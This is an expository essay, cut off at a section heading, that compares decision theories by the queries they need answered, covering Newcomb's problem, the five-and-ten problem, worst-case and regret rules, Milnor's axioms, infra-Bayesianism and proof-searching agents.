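# Decision theories without a probabilistic world model, and the questions they need answered

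## What a decision theory has to ask before it can choose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose among possible actions. Most of the subject rests on the rule that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating it requires a probabilistic world model, which is a representation that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action.

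A smaller group of theories does without the probabilities. An agent built on one of these might search for a proof that a certain action yields a certain payoff. Other agents compare the rows of a table of outcomes, look up how similar choices turned out before, or follow a piece of advice and check whether the promised reward arrives. Each theory still has at least one query, a question that must be answered before the agent can pick an action. Each also needs an answerer, which is whatever supplies the answer: a model, a proof search, a memory, or the world itself when the agent acts.

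The standard theories are the natural place to begin, because they agree about nearly everything except the query.

### One formula, several queries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. When a theory averages the values of an act's possible outcomes, it has to weight each outcome by its probability *if* the agent performs that act, and the standard theories disagree about what that "if" means.

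Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule so as to leave the word open:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. Each decision theory has to supply its own definition of the hooked arrow. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood obey certain axioms will want to maximise a sum of this kind, and his proof works for more than one definition of the arrow.

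Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | action), which is how likely the outcome would be given the news that the agent takes the action. Causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(action)), where "do" is an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. This requires the model to include a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent removes the arrows that lead into its own action, sets the action directly, and recomputes only what lies downstream.

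Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two queries side by side. Let s be a hidden state of the world, such as the contents of a closed box, which the agent cannot see and its action does not cause. Then, summing over hidden states,

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, because an evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state and a causal agent does not. In the older scheme of the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent is given a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. As Everitt and colleagues point out, either formula could have produced that distribution, so whoever wrote down the problem has already chosen between them and Savage's agent doesn't have to.

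The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the different ways causal theorists have phrased their query. In 1972, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional "if I did a, then s would obtain". This has trouble with a coin toss, because it may be false both that the coin would land heads and that it would land tails, and then the probabilities don't sum to one. David Lewis put the causal facts into the states instead. His agent assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend on its act. These hypotheses already include the information about what would happen, so the agent needs no special conditional.

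Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, moves the intervention from the physical act to the algorithm that produces it. The agent asks what follows if this decision algorithm, on these inputs, outputs the action. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but anyone who imagines that sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. In the same way, a functional agent that imagines a different output also imagines changes to its own act and to every accurate prediction or copy of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defended the same query.

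This query is awkward to answer because a fixed algorithm on a fixed input has only one possible output, so any question about a different output assumes something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they cannot define the operation in general. They instead require that the agent be given a graph of what depends on its algorithm, and they consider how to build such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

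### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which these queries lead to different choices was devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed which the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take just that box.

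| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and let dollars stand for utility. For an evidential agent, taking one box is 99 per cent evidence that the million is there:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

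The evidential agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print 999,000 for the first of these figures; they give 990,000 for the same calculation a few pages later.) The agent would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column that consists mostly of Nozick's reply to readers' letters, Gardner reports the break-even accuracy as 0.5005.

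A causal agent cuts the link between its action and the prediction. Write p for its probability that the opaque box is full. Since nothing it does now can change the contents, p is the same in both lines:

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both. This comparison doesn't use the 99 per cent figure. A good predictor will have foreseen the choice, so the agent usually leaves with 1,000.

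A functional agent gets the same numbers as an evidential agent, 990,000 against 11,000, but does so because the prediction depends on what its algorithm outputs, and so changes along with the imagined output. The evidential and functional queries give different answers in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because neither the act nor the algorithm affects whether there are termites.

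Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. The case for one box is that people who take one box get rich. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, answers that the million goes to people who choose irrationally, and that anyone facing the boxes is still guaranteed 1,000 more by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. Nozick had considered letting conditional probabilities decide such cases, but gave up the idea because of examples like that of a man who would prefer a scholar's life, but whose scholarly bent would be a sign that he has inherited a fatal gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" for the man to become a baseball player to make the gene less likely. Opinion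 also differs by audience. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while in a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 21.3 per cent favoured one box and 31.4 per cent favoured both.

### The five-and-ten problem, and agents inside their world

In the other standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. There is no predictor and nothing is hidden, so it should take the ten. The difficulty appears only when the agent can reason about itself. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives one version of the bad argument: suppose I take the 5; I always take the larger sum; so 5 must be more than 10, and I should take the 5.

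Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the problem to show what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, and the player can compare possible inputs from outside it. An embedded agent has no such function, only an environment that contains it, and this creates three difficulties.

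One difficulty is that the agent's action is already determined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program's source code fixes the one action it will select. A claim about what would happen if it did something else is a counterfactual, and an agent that knows its own code well enough can work out that the "if" part is false.

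The evidential query fails when the agent is already certain what it will do. The conditional probability P(outcome | action) is P(outcome and action) divided by P(action). Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that it will take the 5. Then P(take 10) is 0, and so is the probability that it takes the 10 and ends up with ten dollars, so the ratio is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Such certainty is hard to avoid in ordinary probability theory, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program outputs on a known input. If the agent skips actions of probability zero, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of evidential theory, it takes the 5 because it was sure that it would.

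The usual remedy is to keep every probability above zero. Everitt and colleagues impose this condition on the agent's model, though their agent acts deterministically, and they accept that here "model and reality will disagree". The ratio then has a value, but it may be a poor guide. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100 that takes the $1 unless a cosmic ray flips its decision, after which it needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Conditional on taking the $100, it has certainly been hit and is $900 down. So it keeps taking the $1, and its records stay consistent with that prediction. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the zero was never the main problem, because conditioning on an action brings in whatever would in fact have led the agent to take it, and the agent wanted to know something else.

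An agent that is forced to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot foresee, gets real data about both bills. Demski and Garrabrant think this fixes many cases but not all. Their counterexample is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment might go unpredicted and unpunished. The applicant would lose the job if it had a standing policy of theft, but it would never learn that from its experiments.

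The causal query avoids dividing by the probability of the action, because the operator deletes that probability. But the operator has to be applied to a specific part of the model. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate description of a machine has no single item called "the action", only transistors, so someone has to choose which of them count as the action. A model that treats the action as one indivisible node may also leave out relevant facts, such as that some choices take more computation than others and could overheat the hardware.

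The second difficulty is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a full description of it, especially one that includes a full description of the agent itself. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a large set of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with observation, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent cannot store a complete description of even one of them.

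Third, a world bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, or predictors with access to its code. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, a causal agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. The calculation gives weight to an outcome that two identical programs cannot produce, in which one defects while the other cooperates. The same problem arises without perfect copies, such as when programmers can predict their system's choice nine times in ten.

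### Wentworth's claim that the map must be causal

An agent that cannot represent the world in full detail has to work from something coarser. Wentworth (2019) starts from this point in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and argues that some kind of world model is unavoidable.

Wentworth compares an agent's beliefs to a street map and the world to the territory. A map of New York City leaves out potholes, power lines and the position of every atom, yet people can reliably use it to find distances and see which streets connect. Any map smaller than its territory must discard information, so a useful map keeps what is needed for a certain class of queries. Wentworth argues that to maximise expected utility, the agent must evaluate scenarios in which it takes each action, including actions it can tell from its own program that it will not take. The agent has to run these counterfactual queries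 on the map, "so it needs to be a causal model".

The conclusion comes with three requirements. The map and the territory must both have causal structure, a counterfactual on the map must correspond to one in the territory, and the agent must be able to find itself on the map, or at least pick out the parts that its own computation will change, including its copies. Wentworth leaves open how the agent should treat those copies. He also requires all of this to be computable and rules out oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions no program can.

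The first half of this argument is convincing. A small agent has to discard information, and what it can safely discard depends on the questions it will need answered. The step from "counterfactual" to "causal" is less well supported. Two calculators doing the same sum give the same answer without either one causing the other's, so a map that records only causes will mislead an agent playing against its own copy unless the agent adds something about shared algorithms. Wentworth also allows that an agent might have no explicit expectation or utility function, but holds that its decisions would still rest on a map smaller than the territory. A commenter on the post had a more basic doubt about whether anyone yet knows what kind of thing an embedded agent's beliefs should be, since ordinary probability may break down under self-reference.

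The claim is that an agent needs answers about actions it will not take in order to choose, and that those answers must come from the agent's own causal model. An opponent could accept either part without the other. Theories in which an agent chooses by proof, worst case, precedent or trial are the natural test of both, because they were designed to get the answers another way or to need fewer of them.

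### Five questions for any mechanism

The difficulties above suggest what to find out about any such theory.

1. What form does the query take? It may be a conditional probability, an intervention on a graph, a statement to prove, or a request for a remembered case. The form decides whether the query still makes sense for an action that the agent is certain not to take.

2. What answers it? Savage's agent receives the answers along with the problem. Functional theory requires a graph that nobody yet knows how to build. A theory can look economical only because it assumes an answerer that does all the work.

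3. How many answers does it need, and how hard are they to get? Newcomb's problem takes a handful of probabilities. The number grows quickly if the agent chooses a policy, a rule fixing its action for every possible observation, which is the form of functional theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. With two actions and ten possible observations there are already 1,024 policies to compare. They grant that for a realistic model the full calculation would be intractable.

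4. Must the agent be able to locate itself in the world? A causal agent has to find its own action among the transistors. A functional agent has to find every place where something computes or predicts its algorithm, and if it overlooks the predictor in Newcomb's problem it will take both boxes.

5. What goes wrong when the world depends on the answer? Wentworth gives the homely case of a traffic map that recommends an empty road to so many drivers that the road fills up. That answer defeats itself. Other answers make themselves true, which is worse for the agent because it never sees a reason to revise them. In the five-and-ten problem an agent that is convinced the 10 is worthless leaves it on the table, and for an agent that reasons by proof, leaving it there can be the very thing that makes the proof go through.

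## Choosing from a table of outcomes by worst case or regret

The oldest approach to deciding without probabilities is to write the decision as a table. Each row is an action, each column is a state of the world the agent cannot rule out, and each cell gives the utility of that action in that state. An agent with a probabilistic world model would weight the columns by their probabilities. Around 1950, mathematicians and economists proposed several rules for an agent that lacks these probabilities.

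Abraham Wald's rule, maximin, is to take the action whose worst outcome is best. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of each action's best and worst outcomes, for cases in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) tells the history. If α is the weight on the best case,

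score(x) = α × best(x) + (1 − α) × worst(x)

Setting α to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives an agent that looks only at the best case.

Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, also dates from 1951. An action's regret in a state is the gap between its utility there and the highest utility that any available action yields there:

regret(x, s) = max U(y, s) − U(x, s), where y ranges over all available actions

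The agent takes the action whose largest regret is smallest. The much older Laplace rule usually appears beside these three, though it doesn't really avoid probabilities, because it gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility.

The rules can lead to different choices even in a small example. Action a yields 0 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, and action b yields 4 in both. Later the agent discovers a third action, c.

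| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst outcome | Regrets without c | Regrets with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4, 0 | 10, 0 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, 5 | 6, 5 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 0 | | 0, 9 |

When only a and b are available, maximin picks b, because its worst outcome is 4 and a's is 0. Minimax regret picks a, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for b. The Hurwicz rule scores a at 9α and b at 4, so it picks a if α is above 4/9. When c is added, maximin still picks b. Minimax regret switches from a to b, even though the agent doesn't take c, because c raises the best entry for state 1 from 4 to 10. This raises a's largest regret to 10 and b's to only 6.

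Different rules often pick different actions from the same table. *Decision Methods and Models* (Cordone, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives a table of four actions and four states in which the worst-case, best-case, averaging and minimax regret rules each pick a different action. When Cordone adds a fifth action, the action that minimax regret had ranked first drops to a tie for last, and one that had tied for last becomes first.

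The rules also need different information. Maximin needs one number per action, its guaranteed minimum, and the agent doesn't have to know which state would produce it. Once the agent knows that b never yields less than 4, it can reject a after finding a single state in which a yields 0. Regret needs the best entry in every column, so the agent must know how every available action does in every state. An agent that discovers its options one at a time can't be sure of its regret ranking until it has found them all. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) uses a weaker condition that regret does satisfy. Under this condition, adding an action doesn't change the ranking of the others if, in every state, some existing action does at least as well. Action c doesn't qualify, because no other action yields 10 in state 1.

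### Milnor's axioms

With so many rules available, an obvious approach is to list the properties that a good rule should have and see which rule has them. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, did this, and a version published in 1954 became the standard reference. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's axioms formally. In plain words they are:

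- Ordering: the rule ranks all the actions, and the ranking is transitive.
- Symmetry: the names and order of the rows and columns make no difference.
- Strong domination: an action that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds all along a converging series of tables also holds in the limit.
- Linearity: changing the unit or the zero point of the utility scale makes no difference.
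- Row adjunction: adding an action does not change how the others rank.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing column makes no difference.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every entry in one column makes no difference.
- Convexity: if two actions rank equally, a fifty-fifty gamble between them ranks at least as high.

Options a and c show convexity most clearly. Maximin ranks them equally because both can yield 0. An agent that tosses a coin between them expects 5 in state 1 and 4.5 in state 2, so the toss has a better worst case than a, c or even b. This assumes that the state doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

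All four rules satisfy everything from ordering to linearity. They part ways on the rest:

| | Maximin | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Minimax regret | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Column duplication | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Convexity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Adding a bonus to the example shows how maximin fails. Suppose the agent gets an extra 5 in state 1, whichever action it takes. Action a now yields 5 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, while b yields 9 and 4, so maximin switches from b to a even though the bonus is the same for both.

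No rule can satisfy every condition in the table. Milnor proved that only the Laplace rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity together, and the Laplace rule violates column duplication. In the example, the average payoff is 4.5 for a and 4 for b, so the rule picks a. If the agent splits state 1 into two states with identical payoffs, the average for a falls to 3 and the rule picks b.

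People therefore have to choose which axiom to give up. The economist Ken Binmore considers column duplication indispensable, arguing that someone wholly ignorant of the states has no reason to treat two copies of a state as two equally likely possibilities. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) instead rate row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all, and so favour the Laplace rule.

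Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that Binmore's objection proves too much, because it counts against every plausible rule. The proof has four steps.

1. Compare an action that yields (2, 1) with one that yields (1, 2). By symmetry, the agent is indifferent.
2. Split the second state in two. The actions become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and if splitting makes no difference, the agent is still indifferent.
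3. Add the action (2, 2, 1). It has the same payoffs as (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so the agent is indifferent between those two as well.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1).

But (2, 2, 1) is better in the middle state and no worse in the others. To prefer it, an agent has to let the division into states affect its choices or give up one of the other assumptions.

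Hurwicz had used much the same reasoning to reach a different conclusion. If the agent keeps column duplication and accepts indifference in cases like step 4, only an action's best and worst outcomes can affect the choice. An agent that holds that it doesn't matter how the states are divided therefore has only two useful questions to ask about each action, namely what its best and worst possible outcomes are.

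The conditions can be disputed. Schwarz notes that some philosophers let a risk-averse agent break the dominance condition, and that others let a polite person's preference between two things depend on what else is on offer. Schwarz adds that the result still holds for a simple agent that cares only about its immediate pleasure, to which neither exception applies. Gustafsson considers settling the division into states by treating two states as different whenever some possible action, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. This would make the division less arbitrary, but Gustafsson expects it to increase the number of states enormously.

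Puppe and Schlag raise a separate worry about maximin. Suppose a firm faces either a recession or a boom, and the most it could earn in a recession is less than the least it could earn in a boom. Maximin then compares plans only by how they do in the recession. It prefers a plan that yields 1 in the recession and 10 in the boom to one that yields 0 and 20. Milnor's axioms usually single out maximin when they include convexity and row adjunction, but here they also allow a rule that ignores the recession and takes the worst case among the good states. The argument for maximin works only if the payoffs in different states overlap, because otherwise the symmetry axiom has nothing to apply to.

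### Newcomb's problem with two sets of columns

The table for Newcomb's problem usually has one column for each prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version whose columns are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The payoffs for each action are the same four numbers, differently arranged:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
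|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in both columns of the first pair, but not in both columns of the second. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) discusses both arrangements for a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who gives the "right" column a probability of 0.9 takes one box, as an evidential agent does.

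Rearranging the columns doesn't change what an agent without probabilities chooses under maximin, the Hurwicz rule or minimax regret. Under maximin, the agent compares worst cases of 0 and 1,000 in either arrangement and takes both boxes. Under the Hurwicz rule, it takes both boxes for every α, because taking both always scores exactly 1,000 more. Regrets depend on how the entries line up, but an agent using minimax regret still takes both boxes in each version. With the "right" and "wrong" columns, the largest regret is 1,001,000 for taking one box and 999,000 for taking both.

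If the predictor never makes mistakes, the agent can delete the "wrong" column. The remaining column offers 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so every rule now selects one box. In the version with one column per prediction, both columns remain, because the predictor may have expected either choice. Two cells, the 0 and the 1,001,000, become impossible, but these rules can't leave out a cell without its column, so they all still select both boxes. In the first table, even a one-in-a-billion chance of error restores the "wrong" column, and maximin then selects both boxes again.

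The usual rule for choosing columns is that the states must be independent of the acts, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires. The student who decides not to study breaks this rule by using "pass" and "fail" as columns. Its chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two, including their negations, is possible. It is probabilistically independent if the act provides no evidence about the state, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it.

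In Newcomb's problem, these standards disagree about which states can serve as the table's columns. The prediction is causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. Whether the prediction is right is probabilistically independent of the act if the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, but it is not causally independent, because the agent's choice makes the earlier prediction right or wrong. Drawing the columns, like supplying the probabilities for Savage's agent, therefore means taking a side between causal and evidential decision theory. An agent without probabilities cannot state the probabilistic standard, so it is left with the causal one, which requires knowing what its acts influence, or the logical one, which requires knowing which combinations of act and state are possible.

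Schmidtz and Wright are causal theorists about the case where the agent knows that its choice doesn't affect the opaque box, and they take both boxes there. If the agent cannot rule out such an influence, they would take one. For uncertainty of this kind they recommend making the causal question itself the columns. Their example is a smoker who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene causes both. Let M be the utility of avoiding the extra risk of cancer and K the much smaller pleasure of smoking:

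| | Smoking doesn't cause cancer | Smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | M | M |
| Smoke | M + K | K |

Nothing the smoker does affects which column is true, so the table is sound, and maximin says not to smoke.

The same repair works in general if each column lists what every available action would lead to. But then each cell is a counterfactual, and someone has to decide which columns to include. If the agent includes every possible assignment of outcomes to actions, each action leads to the worst possible outcome in some column, and maximin can't choose between them. The agent gets a recommendation only by ruling out some of those assignments, and none of the rules specifies how.

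### Sets of probability distributions

Knowledge often falls somewhere between a full set of probabilities and none. An agent might know that a coin is biased towards heads without knowing by how much. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory for such cases, now called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that it considers admissible. It works out each action's expected utility under every distribution in C, and values the action at the lowest result:

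value(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose that in the earlier example the agent knows only that the probability of state 2 is between 0.3 and 0.7. Action a has an expected utility of 9 times that probability, so its value is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and the agent prefers b, which has a value of 4. If the range were 0.5 to 0.7, a would have a value of 4.5 and the agent would prefer it. The rule is the same as ordinary maximin when the range is 0 to 1, and the same as ordinary expected utility maximization when the range contains only one number.

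This theory still uses probability, but it doesn't require a single distribution. Every member of C is a complete distribution over the states, and the agent has to calculate more expected utilities than it would with one distribution, although in this example the two ends of the range are enough. The answerer needs to know less, because it no longer has to choose one distribution when the evidence doesn't support a choice.

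The theory's axioms include a weakened form of the independence condition behind expected utility. As Puppe and Schlag state it, mixing two actions with the same sure payoff must not change which one the agent prefers. The agent may change its preference if the payoff mixed in varies from state to state, because the mixture could then work as a hedge, as the coin toss between a and c did.

### Infra-Bayesianism

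*Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of posts that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, extends this idea to agents that act and learn over time. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant to handle non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this situation if its hypotheses must completely describe a world bigger than itself.

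An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, in an endless string of bits, the even-numbered bits might come from a fair coin and the odd-numbered bits from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The agent's hypothesis is then the set of all distributions in which the even bits are fair coin flips, however the odd bits behave. The agent can make plans about the even bits and assume the worst about the odd ones.

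The query concerns a policy, and the set of distributions may itself depend on that policy. Write H(π) for the set that goes with policy π:

value(π) = min over P in H(π) of the expected utility of π under P

The set's dependence on π lets the agent handle Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, the set for "take one box" contains only distributions in which the million is there, and the set for "take both" contains only distributions in which it is missing. Taking one box therefore has a value of 1,000,000 and taking both has a value of 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

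Kosoy and Appel also have a way to get this result without letting the set depend on the policy, which they call the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis allows the predictor to guess anything, and the agent's utility is infinite whenever the guess is wrong:

| | Guess: one box | Guess: both boxes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

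An agent that looks only at worst cases ignores infinite payoffs, so giving impossible cells an infinite payoff removes them individually from the calculation. A plain table could only drop whole columns. The trick depends on looking at the worst case, so an agent that looked at best cases would instead need a payoff of minus infinity for wrong guesses.

Choosing by the lowest value can give odd results when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 1 per cent and 100 per cent, whichever policy it adopts. The worst case for taking one box is 1 per cent accuracy, which gives 10,000, and the worst case for taking both is 100 per cent accuracy, which gives 1,000. So the agent takes one box, although an evidential agent would do so only if the predictor were at least slightly better than chance. This happens because the agent finds the minimum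 separately for each policy, and so evaluates them under different assumptions about the same predictor.

Learning creates another difficulty, because the worst case can change for bad reasons when evidence arrives. Suppose an agent is considering two distributions, A and B, and observes an event that had a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. Its current plan will now yield 8 if A is right and 2 if B is right. If the event had not happened, the plan would have yielded 10 under either. The observation ought to make the agent care less about B. But if the agent multiplies each remaining payoff by the probability of the event and leaves out the 10, it gets 4 for A and 0.02 for B, and B becomes the worst case because the event was so unlikely under B.

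Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by also counting what they would have received in the branches that didn't happen. That adds 0.5 × 10 to the figure for A and 0.99 × 10 to that for B, for totals of 9 and 9.92, so A is the worst case, as it was before the observation. Kosoy and Appel proved that an agent that updates this way never wants to abandon a plan it made in advance. To update this way, the agent needs an answer about what it would have received in worlds it already knows are not its own.

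One objection to worst-case reasoning is that something terrible is always possible, such as a meteor strike that kills the agent whatever it does. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem if the agent can assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95 per cent to a hypothesis about a gambling game and 5 per cent to the meteor. The meteor lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But if the agent has no probability for the meteor and puts it in the same set as everything else, the meteor is always the worst case. The agent then chooses whatever policy is best if the meteor hits, such as spending its time saying goodbye.

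The main argument for using the worst case is that it provides a guarantee, and best-case reasoning provides no similar one. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and the true environment fits one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least the utility that this hypothesis guarantees.

Recent work puts limits on how much an agent loses while it learns. In this work, "regret" means the agent's total shortfall, over many rounds, from what the best policy could guarantee, whereas Savage's regret compares acts within one state. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a set of distributions. It gives an algorithm and proves two upper bounds on its regret, one that holds in general and one for cases where the best option is ahead by a clear gap. It also proves lower bounds, which show how regret must grow with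 three of the quantities that describe the problem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to decisions that move the agent from one situation to another. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with standard reinforcement learning agents and finds that the infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case. Infra-Bayesian agents maximise worst-case performance, so this is the comparison on which they should do best.

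The 2025 paper also describes a kind of hypothesis that requires very few answers. In each situation, it recommends one action and predicts only that the expected reward, plus a score for the situation that follows, will be at least a certain amount. It allows anything to happen after any other action. An agent that reasons from the worst case can use this hypothesis because it values the other actions at the lowest possible reward and compares that with the predicted minimum. The agent still has a figure for every action, as Wentworth said it must, but for all except the recommended one, the figure comes from assuming the worst and requires no causal model.

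## Choosing by searching for proofs

A proof-searching agent starts from a program that describes its world and deduces from the source code what each action would yield. By contrast, maximin requires someone to draw up a table of outcomes first, and an infra-Bayesian agent needs someone to specify its sets of distributions.

Agents of this kind belong to updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that began with a proposal by Wei Dai in 2009. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes Dai's version, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of each policy it could follow, conditional on the statement that its own algorithm always follows that policy. This is close to the query in functional decision theory and has the same difficulty of conditioning on a statement that may be false. The proof-based version of UDT uses logical implication instead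 of conditional probabilities.

### An agent that reads its world's source code

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described the first such agent. The world is a deterministic program U, which takes no input and returns a utility. The agent is a program A inside it, and U calls A wherever it needs to know what the agent does. A has the source code of both programs. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes two lines, where 1 stands for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

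opaque box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and otherwise 0

U() = opaque box if A() = 1, and otherwise opaque box + 1,000

The first line is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent's query is whether a formal system can prove a sentence of this form:

A() = a → U() = u

The system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express facts about what programs output. The answer to each query is yes or no, with no probabilities involved.

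The arrow is a material conditional, which means "not P, or Q" and is therefore true whenever P is false. If the agent takes both boxes, then "A() = 1 → U() = 0" is true, and it would still be true with any other number in place of 0. An agent that asked which conditionals are true would learn nothing about the actions it doesn't take. A commenter on Slepnev's post shows that an agent can choose badly even if everything it is told is true. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2, which makes both conditionals true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

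Slepnev's agent searches through all proofs up to some maximum length, collects every proven conditional that links an action to a utility, and takes the action with the largest utility it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it soon proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000, because both facts follow from the two lines of U, whatever the code of A is.

A proof that one box yields 0 would not mislead this agent, provided that the length limit is generous. The two results for one box would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. PA would then also prove that one box yields a billion, since a false "if" implies anything. The agent would find this proof too and take one box, which would make PA's theorem false. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, this can't happen, so there is no proof that one box yields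 0. Soundness also makes the conditional that the agent acts on true, and since the agent makes its first half true by acting, the second half is true as well.

The weak point is the length limit, because nothing in U determines what it should be. An agent without a limit must still stop searching at some point, perhaps before it has found the proof it needs.

### How a proof can make itself true

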